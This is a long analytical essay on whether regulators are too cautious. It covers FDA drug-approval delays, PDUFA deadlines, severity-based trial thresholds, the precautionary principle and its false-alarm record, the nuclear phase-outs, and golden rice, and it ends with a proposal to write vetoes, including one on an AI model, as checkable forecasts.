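The gap was widest for drugs against heart disease and high blood pressure. From 1963 to 1973, new blood-pressure drugs continued to reach the market in Britain while the FDA approved none, according to a 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive. Cardiovascular disease was the main cause of death in the United States throughout that period. It is hard to estimate how many deaths the delay caused, because American stroke deaths fell after 1973 partly because of a public education campaign on blood pressure.

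A later update, *The drug lag*, covers 1977 to 1987. Britain got a new drug first in 114 cases and the United States in 41. Among drugs that reached both countries, Britain's average lead was about five years when it was first, and America's was about two and a half. But the count of exclusive drugs had become much more even, at 70 for Britain and 54 for the United States. The British lead also varied a lot by type of drug:

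| Type of drug | Average British lead, 1977–87 |
|---|---|
| Respiratory | 5.1 years |
| Cardiovascular | 3.2 years |
| Central nervous system | 3.2 years |
| Anti-cancer | 2.9 years |
| Anaesthetic and painkilling | 2.0 years |
| Gastrointestinal | 2.0 years |
| Endocrine | 1.4 years |
| Anti-infective | 0.8 years |

These comparisons show that Americans waited longer, but not how much of the wait the FDA caused, since a company also decides where to apply first. A count of drugs also gives the fifth version of an existing pill the same weight as the first effective treatment for a disease. Because Britain got new drugs earlier, it suffered more harm from them than the United States did. That harm was small compared with the harm from medicines as a whole, and older drugs would have caused some of it anyway.

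### Deadlines, fees and haste

Congress tried to shorten the wait for drug approval in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies pay the FDA to review their applications and the agency commits to deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA's target is to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

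Philipson and Sun estimated that this speed gained patients and companies $18–31 billion through earlier sales, and that reduced safety cost no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. Even the least favourable pair of figures leaves a net benefit of $1.4 billion. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the published account of the PDUFA study, gives a wider range for the gain of $14–31 billion.

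The estimate of harm is less reliable than the estimate of the gain, because one popular drug can change it. Vioxx was a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in 2004 after studies linked it to heart attacks. If the data behind the estimate miss many of those heart attacks, the harm could be far greater than the estimated maximum. The estimate of the gain doesn't prove that the FDA's standard had been too strict, because the fees paid for more reviewers, and a larger staff can reach the same decisions sooner.

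A deadline can also make staff hurry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Haste may not be the cause, since doubtful cases may take reviewers longer and so be decided close to the deadline. Others have questioned how robust the result is.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of that difficulty by looking at dates with no official significance. The data include 3,312 American applications from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals in Europe and Asia. Across the whole sample, regulators approved 18.6 percent of drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year, but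 neither increase appeared where people don't celebrate the holiday.

Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, after adjusting for the disease, the year and other differences. Drugs approved in December were no more novel or complicated than the rest, and companies did not seem to time their applications for December approval. The December surge was larger in years when fewer drugs had been approved in the preceding months, and drugs from those especially busy Decembers had even more reported adverse effects. A rough calculation put the toll at 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year.

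That range is wide, and it depends on voluntary reports, which miss many cases and are more numerous for popular drugs. It also leaves out the patients whom hurried approvals helped. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are normally too strict, laxer approvals in December could do more good than harm. But even an agency that should relax its standard would have no reason to do so only in the last ten days of the month.

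### How many useless drugs a trial should let through

By convention, US drug trials allow a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will succeed by luck, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

They start with a trial that gives one group of patients the drug and an equally large group a placebo or existing treatment. The result is a number, *Z*, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical chance variation in that difference. If the drug is useless, *Z* varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the drug works, *Z* varies in the same way around a higher value, *s*, which grows with the square root of the number of patients. The regulator approves the drug if *Z* is above a cut-off, conventionally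 1.96, which a useless drug exceeds 2.5 percent of the time.

Lowering the cut-off lets through more useless drugs and more good ones, so the next step is to put a number on the harm from each error. Approving a useless drug exposes every future patient to side effects, with a harm of *c*₁ each. Rejecting a good drug leaves every patient's disease as it is, with a harm of *c*₂ each. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both from national data on the burden of disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For *c*₂, they added a disease's deaths to the years people spent disabled by it, weighted by severity, and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, for which good treatments exist. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as *c*₁ for every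 drug.

The best cut-off is the point at which a small change in either direction would add as much expected cost from one error as it saved from the other. If a new drug is as likely to work as not, that point is

cut-off = *s*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*s*

When the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and from a good one. The cut-off moves down when the disease is worse than the side effects.

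The size of the trial must also be chosen. A larger trial separates good drugs from useless ones more clearly, but it exposes more volunteers to a drug that may be useless and delays a good one for everyone else. For pancreatic cancer, the best compromise was 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *s* about 2.83 if a working drug has a modest benefit. Half of *s* is 1.42. The cost ratio is about 10, whose logarithm is 2.32, and dividing that by 2.83 gives 0.82. Subtracting 0.82 from 1.42 gives a cut-off of about 0.60 (0.587 before rounding), which a useless drug would pass 27.9 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, the side effects are the slightly greater harm, the trial needs 2,414 patients in each group, and the cut-off rises to 2.25.

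| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Useless drugs that should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

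The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

By this calculation, the usual 2.5 percent standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases. It is too lax for the other five (chronic lung disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer), which account for about three-quarters of all the cases in the data.

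The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumed chance that a candidate drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this chance from 50 to 60 percent would raise the share of useless drugs that should pass from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. Putting a 20 percent chance into the same formulas lowers that share to about 7 percent, which is still looser than the convention. A looser rule might also attract weaker candidates, which would reduce the chance that a drug works. Even if half of all candidates work, about 22 percent of the drugs approved under the looser rule would be useless, compared with about 3 percent under a conventional trial. The calculation counts side effects but not what patients and insurers spend on drugs that don't work.

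The FDA seems to be moving towards one part of this approach. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, as the main analysis in a drug trial. These methods would help estimate the chance that a drug works. Setting the cut-off by the severity of the disease is a separate decision that needs a general rule for weighing misses against false alarms.

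### Rejected first, approved later

Some rejected drugs later reach the market, but counting them may not be a reliable way to count false alarms. Sacks and colleagues followed 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them in the first round and rejected the other 151. By mid-2013 it had approved 71 of the rejected drugs, after a median delay of 435 days. The delays ranged from 47 days to 2,374 days, or six and a half years.

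Those 71 approvals don't show that the original rejections were mistaken, because in many cases the application had changed. For 24 of the 151 rejected drugs, the dose was unsettled, and the company could run another trial and reapply with a better dose. Another 23 had satisfactory evidence of safety and benefit but failed on manufacturing or labelling, which a company can fix without changing the drug. The US government's decision to lift its controls on Fable 5 is hard to interpret for the same reason, since Anthropic had added a new classifier by then.

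Rejecting a good drug can also be the right decision. The FDA often turns a drug down because the evidence doesn't yet show whether it works, and later evidence may be favourable. Patients who needed the drug in the meantime still lost something. Whether the rejection was a mistake depends on what the reviewers could have known at the time, and on whether the extra evidence was worth a wait of 435 days.

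Of the drugs rejected over doubts about safety alone, 62 percent eventually won approval, often because a warning label or a risk-management programme was enough. Of those rejected over doubts about benefit alone, 31 percent did. In 11 cases, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of those drugs during the study. These rejections seem the most likely to have been correct, though the differences in deaths may have been small enough to arise by chance.

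Meanwhile, 64 of the rejected drugs never came back. Some were surely worthless, but others may have been useful drugs whose makers ran out of money or patience. A count of later approvals misses these false alarms.

Sacks and colleagues found that only one of the 222 drugs approved in those 12 years had left the market for safety reasons. Valdecoxib, a painkiller related to Vioxx, was withdrawn in 2005 over heart and skin reactions. That record is reassuring, but withdrawal is a high bar for counting an approval as a miss, because regulators deal with most problems found after approval by changing the label. The newest drugs in the sample had also been on sale for only a few months. Another limitation is that Sacks works at the FDA, and the agency's own reviewers classified the reasons for rejection.

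### Guarding a reputation

The December figures don't fit very well with a common explanation of the FDA's caution. Critics often say the agency blocks too much out of fear, because an official who approves a bad drug may face a congressional hearing, while one who delays a good drug faces nothing. Officials can finish with an application just as effectively by rejecting it as by approving it, yet the hurried approvals turned out to be the more dangerous ones, so at least some of the haste led to approval. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because the number of approvals is visible at once and people compare agencies by it, while side effects may take years to emerge. Companies and patient groups also mostly campaign for approval.

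In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who also worked on the deadline study, argues that the FDA's power rests on its reputation with several audiences, including scientists, doctors, Congress, drug companies and patients. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation and is hard to undo, because withdrawing the drug draws attention to the mistake. This makes the agency cautious, as the simpler theory predicts. But delay also damages its reputation when the people waiting are organised and sympathetic. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, and they made sure the public could identify people harmed by the delay.

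If this account is right, the FDA should move faster when patients are vocal than when nobody is paying attention. First-round approval rates roughly fit this pattern. In the data from Sacks and colleagues, the FDA approved 72 percent of cancer drugs at the first attempt but only 31 percent of drugs for lung disease and allergies. It approved 68 percent of drugs with priority review, which is meant for serious conditions with poor existing treatments, at the first attempt, compared with 40 percent of other drugs.

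An agency that cared only about patients' health would produce much the same pattern, since the Montazerhodjat and Lo calculation also supports leniency for deadly diseases. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare equally severe diseases that received very different amounts of publicity. The approval rates are still evidence against the idea that the FDA fears only one kind of error, or at least that it fears that error equally for every drug.

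### Too slow for some drugs, too quick for others

The best evidence that the FDA was too cautious comes from heart and blood-pressure drugs in the decade after 1962. These diseases were common and deadly, the agency approved almost no new drugs for them, and Britain's less cautious approach provides a comparison. The evidence is much weaker for anti-infective drugs in the 1980s, when Americans waited on average less than ten months longer than the British. Reviews became much faster after 1992, probably to patients' net benefit, and the better-documented problem since then is that the FDA has rushed decisions around particular dates.

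For new drugs today, the severity of the disease matters more than how cautious the agency is in general. Patients with pancreatic cancer have a good argument for a looser standard, but the same reasoning supports larger trials and a stricter standard for a pill that millions of people with a manageable condition will take for years.

Pandemic vaccines are an extreme case because every week of delay affects nearly everyone. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Applying that result to ordinary drugs would be a mistake, because they rarely offer so much to so many people at once.

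In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher programme that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. The first drugs approved under it have been on sale for about a year at most, which is too short for slow-developing side effects to show. The programme will be hard to judge even later, because officials choose which drugs receive a voucher, and those drugs may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their safety.

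## The precautionary principle and the dispute over false alarms

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a possible harm before anyone has proved the harm. The FDA applies a version of it when it stops a company from selling a drug until the company has shown that the drug is safe and works. Governments also apply such rules to chemicals, food and genetically modified crops. Critics say the result is a long list of needless restrictions, while defenders say that few of the restrictions on that list turn out to be needless when checked.

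### The weak and strong versions

West German officials built their environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. Sunstein noted in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that variations of the principle appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Their wording differs a good deal, but most are either weak or strong versions.

The governments that signed the Rio Declaration in 1992 endorsed the weak version of the principle, agreeing that where damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective measures. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The EU's food law of 2002, one of the texts collected in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, allows regulators to take provisional measures against a possible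 danger while they wait for better evidence.

Under the strong version, the person who wants to go ahead must prove that the activity is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) came close to this, advising that when people don't fully understand an activity's possible harms, "the activities should not proceed". A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 said more plainly that the proponent of an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defines the strong version in legal terms. If an activity poses a serious threat, regulators should presume that it needs restricting, even when they don't know how large the threat is, and its proponent has to overturn that presumption.

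The weak and strong versions of the principle differ most when there is little evidence either way. An overseer who follows the weak version may then block or allow, but one who follows the strong version has to block. American chemicals law long defaulted to allowing. Under a 1976 act, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and Sachs reported that basic toxicity data were missing for most of the chemicals in cookware, toys and cosmetics. Manufacturers had little reason to produce data that could only be used against them. Congress tightened the law in 2016.

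### Warnings that governments ignored

The defenders' main collection of evidence is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor. Both are largely case histories in which someone noticed a danger early and governments acted decades later.

Asbestos is the best-known example of a slow response to early warnings. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. In 1930 a British government study of 363 workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain then introduced rules on dust, but brought only two prosecutions under them in 37 years. It did not ban asbestos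 completely until 1998. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, put the likely toll in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over 35 years.

Asbestos diseases take so long to appear that the evidence was always out of date. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, typically develops about 40 years after exposure. Factories became less dusty in the meantime, so a company could always say that the sick had worked in the earlier conditions and that the present ones were safe. Nobody could refute this for another 20 years or more. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that excluded the colleagues whom the dust had killed.

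Leaded petrol is a closer test of the strong version, because people argued openly about the burden of proof. In the 1920s General Motors and its partners began selling a lead compound that stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. About a dozen workers who made it died, and New York State banned leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes the one-day conference that the head of the US Public Health Service called in May 1925. Several medical professors argued that the industry should have to show that the fuel was safe for the public. The president of the company selling the additive called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some laboratory animals had died.

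The company suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory hands, and it found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might reveal harm, and it urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive. By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air of the United States and Europe. Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly once countries phased out leaded petrol.

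If the industry had been required to prove in 1925 that leaded petrol was safe, sales would presumably have stayed suspended. That veto would have done fairly little damage even if lead had turned out to be harmless, because there was a substitute. American tests in 1933 found that petrol with 20 percent alcohol gave almost exactly the same power as leaded petrol.

The asbestos figures support the principle less directly. According to a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. But most experts had accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so the 34,000 were harmed because established evidence was ignored. A precautionary rule would have made a difference much earlier, when Deane's report might have justified better ventilation and a survey of workers' health, though probably not a ban on a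 material that also prevented deaths by fire.

A more general problem with the collection is that its editors mostly chose cases they already knew had ended badly. Such cases show how much harm a miss can cause, but not how many similar warnings came to nothing. The agency recognised this gap. While preparing the 2001 volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precaution that had proved needless, but received none they considered suitable.

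### Risks on every side

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because, applied consistently, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who must block anything that might be dangerous has to block nuclear reactors, because they might melt down, and the coal plants that would replace them, because their smoke kills people. The regulator can't leave homes without heating either, because that is also dangerous.

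Sunstein argues that people think the rule gives an answer because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size. They tend to assume that nature is benign and new technology is not. Dramatic dangers such as plane crashes come to mind more easily than heat waves. When people focus on one hazard, they often overlook the side effects of the measure against it. One such side effect was that American heart patients had to wait for British drugs after 1962. Sunstein does not object to acting on a small chance of disaster, which he compares to buying insurance.

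The defenders reply that precaution has to be proportionate. Under the European Environment Agency's current definition, regulators should weigh the advantages and disadvantages of both action and inaction, and decide case by case how strong the evidence must be. Sachs argues that the strong version can include a cost-benefit test, in which the company must prove that its product's benefits exceed the costs. He also points out that American law already requires advance approval for drugs and many other things, and that the country still functions. He doesn't propose the strong version as a rule for every risk.

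This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because a rule that covers only new drugs, or only new chemicals, does tell an official what to do. But much of Sunstein's point still holds, since an official who weighs the risks on both sides is no longer following the slogan "better safe than sorry". The strong version is reduced to a rule about who pays for the research and what happens when the results are unclear. Both matter, as the leaded petrol case shows, but a default of "no" is cautious only if going without the product is reasonably safe.

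Economists had defined this weighing more precisely long before. The National Academies describe a 1978 analysis by Page, in which a regulator needs to know how harmful each kind of error would be and how likely it is. Page argued that when the possible harm is many times greater than the possible benefit, reasonable doubt about safety may be enough to justify a restriction. Kaivanto (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. Some groups lobby for precaution and others for an "innovation principle", meant to keep regulation friendly to new products. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible as long as regulators consider the harm from mistakes in both directions.

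### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

How much weight false alarms deserve depends partly on how often precaution produces them. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) investigated this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", followed up the references and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, mostly in a handful of books and other works by critics, with titles or themes like "unfounded health scares".

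A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, regulators had taken a binding measure against a suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose the risk.

For evidence, the team looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national academies and agencies, and at individual journal articles only if there was nothing better. If expert bodies disagreed, the team rejected the claim of a false alarm unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation of the disagreement that supported the claim.

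Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all 88 cases with the category that each received:

| Category | Cases | Reason for the category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Evidence uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators took no binding measure | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
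| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The activity posed other risks | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Met both conditions | Saccharin |

In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats does not seem to operate in humans. Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no more foods for irradiation until the 1980s. Reviews of several hundred studies have since found irradiated food safe to eat.

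The remaining two cases were government programmes rather than vetoes. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to devastate the crop again, but the disease returned in a much milder form. In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died, led President Ford to order vaccine for the whole population. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

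A decision that led to a false alarm can still have been reasonable. Hansen and Tickner point out that new flu strains had until then always led to major epidemics, and that nobody in 1977 could have known that saccharin's effect was peculiar to rats. They are more critical of how officials chose the vaccination plan. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the disease spread, which would have prevented most of the harm from the injections, but the advisory committee never discussed this properly.

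Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. The later chapter goes further and calls false alarms "few and far between" compared with misses.

### Why the true number could be much higher

The finding discredits the books that most of the cases came from. Nearly a third of the supposed scares were real dangers, including PCBs, the thinning of the ozone layer and the effect of second-hand smoke on the lungs. The entries in such a list need checking before anyone cites it as proof of over-regulation. But the number four is a poor estimate of how often regulators block something harmless.

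All 88 cases are alarms that somebody complained about in print. Nobody complains in print about a product that a company abandoned because it expected a refusal, so the list omits such products. It also omits the heart drugs that reached Americans years late and the precautionary measures that nobody disputed, many of which were probably right. The share of complaints that hold up could therefore be higher or lower than the share of restrictions that were mistaken.

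The two verdicts also require different amounts of evidence. A case counts as a false alarm only when scientists are confident that there is no harm, and for cancer that confidence is very rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Most harmless substances would end up among the 32 cases on which "the jury is still out".

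Those 32 unresolved cases are enough to change the result. With the 28 real risks and four false alarms, they bring the total to 64. False alarms would make up 6 percent of that total if every unresolved case turned out to be a real danger, and 56 percent if every one turned out to be harmless.

Researchers have since studied some of the unresolved cases further, including mobile phones. Needleman and Gee recall that the European Environment Agency itself issued warnings about mobile phones and head cancers in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

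A ban can also keep a case unresolved, because it removes the users whom researchers would study and the sales that would pay for the research. Saccharin stayed on sale in the United States with a warning label, while the sweetener cyclamate has been off the American market since about 1970, and Hansen and Tickner class it as unresolved. The contrast is only suggestive, since people in many other countries kept eating cyclamate. An alarm may also stimulate research. Saccharin and irradiated food both had backers with a reason to keep paying for tests, and Hansen and Tickner note that the two are now among the most thoroughly tested hazards.

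Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the classification of the 28 risks as real. He says the team counted some risks as real although nobody had demonstrated even a potential for harm. For example, he says it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently, and they published their categories so that others could try.

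The definition also leaves out some of the harm that critics care about most. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, counts as an unregulated alarm because no regulator banned it. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. The evidence did not support that claim, and American women had no approved drug for the condition until 2013. The definition also puts trade-offs between risks in a separate category, although Sunstein's objection is that a measure aimed at a real danger can kill more people than it saves.

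We also can't learn much about which error is more common by comparing the number of false alarms with the number of misses. The agency's editors picked the misses because they were disasters, while Hansen and colleagues put each false alarm through a strict test.

### Deaths after the nuclear shutdowns

Another approach is to measure the harm of a single precautionary decision. The best-studied examples come from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan and Germany closed reactors that were already running, so construction costs had little to do with those decisions. The American record is not among these examples. Hansen and Tickner show that American utilities were cancelling and postponing reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mainly because of high interest rates and weak demand for electricity.

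*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, studies Japan after power companies replaced nuclear electricity with imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions but much less in others. Deaths in cold weather increased more where prices rose more, apparently because people heated their homes less. The paper estimates 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population.

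The regional comparison is a strength because it rules out anything that affected all of Japan equally, but it doesn't rule out other differences that coincided with the price rises. Regions that had relied most on nuclear power also faced the strongest official appeals to save electricity, and some people may have turned down the heating for that reason. Any resulting deaths would still be due to the shutdown, but not to the higher prices.

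Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. But closing the other reactors could only prevent a further accident, so the 1,280 deaths should instead be compared with the chance of another accident multiplied by the harm it would have done. Even so, the shutdown looks like a mistake if that chance was low, especially as the study leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

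*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, compares the phase-out with a simulation in which the closed reactors stayed open. The simulation uses a statistical model, trained on hourly power plant records, of how each plant responds to demand, fuel prices and the output of other plants. In this comparison, the phase-out mostly led to more coal power and imported electricity. The 2019 version of the study estimates that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowers the cost estimate to €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

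Jarvis and colleagues found that even high estimates of the savings on accidents and nuclear waste were well below the cost of the closures. Their model assumes that wind and solar output would have been the same with or without the closures, so if the closures encouraged Germany to build more of either, the true cost was smaller. The estimate of accident risk is also less certain than that of pollution, because there have been very few large reactor accidents. Even so, the benefit of closing the reactors would have to be several times larger than the study's estimates to reverse the conclusion.

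### The cost of delaying golden rice

Golden rice is a harder case, because no country was growing it when the delay began. Scientists altered this rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay in approving the crop. Campaigners for genetically modified crops have often quoted this figure as the harm caused by precaution.

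It rests on a comparison between India as it was and an imagined India in which farmers began growing golden rice soon after 2000. The rice was not ready then. The first version, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not report a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to plant. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led this work, said its leading candidate had yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Stone and Glover, researchers who followed the project in the Philippines, argue that such problems explain the delay better than protests or regulation do.

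Supporters of the crop reply that regulation slowed the breeding too, since strict rules made each field trial expensive and pushed the developers to concentrate on a single genetic line early on. This is plausible, so nobody can neatly divide the lost years between regulators and plant breeders. But a calculation that assigns all of them to the opposition is too high. Wesseler and Zilberman asked instead how large the Indian government's worries must have been to justify the delay. Their model, which allows for the value of waiting before a step that is hard to reverse, gave an answer of at least $199 million a year. The estimate of lost years of life came from assumptions about how many people would eat the rice and how much it would help them.

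The Philippines may eventually provide better evidence. Its regulators approved golden rice for commercial growing in 2021, after it passed their safety review. In April 2024 a court revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the effects on health and the environment. The delay after that ruling, at least, was clearly the result of a veto.

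## Writing a veto as a forecast and choosing its threshold

A lack of scientific certainty stopped golden rice, and national security concerns stopped Fable 5. Reasons this broad would fit almost any new crop or AI model, and no later event could prove them wrong. An overseer can do better by writing down the forecast behind the veto in a form that others can check, and stating separately how much risk is too much.

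### What people read into "a serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that approved the warning, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 percent, and the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent.

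Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds.

Printing a numerical range beside a word such as "unlikely" helps readers more than linking to a glossary of official meanings. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant by such words. Their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 percent on average. A link to the official table made little difference, but printing the range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66 percent. Readers also interpret the same word differently depending on how severe the harm is. When they see only words, they tend to overestimate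 low probabilities, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Both problems affect the many vetoes that rest on a low probability of severe harm.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested some analysts' objection that a number gives guesswork false precision. They took 888,328 forecasts of political events by 1,832 volunteers, rounded each to the middle of the band that a verbal phrase would cover, and measured how much the Brier score worsened. The average error grew by 31 percent with two bands (roughly "likely" and "unlikely"), 12 percent with three, and less than 2 percent with the seven bands of the official vocabularies.

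Even carefully chosen words can be too imprecise for a veto. If the probability scale is divided into seven equal bands, the lowest runs from 0 to 14 percent, and a 1 percent chance of a lethal accident may call for a different decision from a 10 percent chance. Inside that band, rounding worsened the scores of "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of participants, by a median of 32 percent. For participants as a whole, the median score improved very slightly. Skilled forecasters can apparently tell 2 percent from 10 percent, but "2 percent" from an untrained overseer may mean little more than "very unlikely".

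### The veto record

For example, one official gave a warning on the day of the June order against Fable 5. The table restates it as a record that someone could check. The figures and details in the last column are hypothetical.

| Field | The official's version | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Leaving the model available | Anthropic keeps Fable 5 open to the public with the classifiers it had on 12 June |
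| Harm, and how to recognise it | National security concerns | An intruder uses an AI model to exploit a software flaw at a federal agency or power company and interrupts its service for more than a day, according to the official incident report |
| Time limit | Perhaps weeks | The intrusion happens between 13 June and 31 July, and a named official checks the reports the following January |
| Probability if the action goes ahead | None given | 3 percent |
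| Probability if the government blocks it | None given | 2 percent, because attackers can use other models |
| Cost of delay | None given | Seven weeks without the model for all its users, including defenders who look for flaws with it |
| Evidence that would change the decision | Better government security | Models already on sale find the same flaws and write the same exploit |

The description of the harm deliberately does not name Fable 5. If it covered only attacks made with that model, the probability of harm under a veto would be zero by definition, and any veto would look completely effective. Here the veto lowers the risk from 3 percent to 2 percent, and that reduction is all the government gets in return for the delay.

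While a veto is in force, an overseer can test only the second probability against what happens. Seven weeks without harm are very little evidence of whether a 2 percent forecast was accurate, but an overseer who kept many such records could check whether harms followed its vetoes about as often as it expected.

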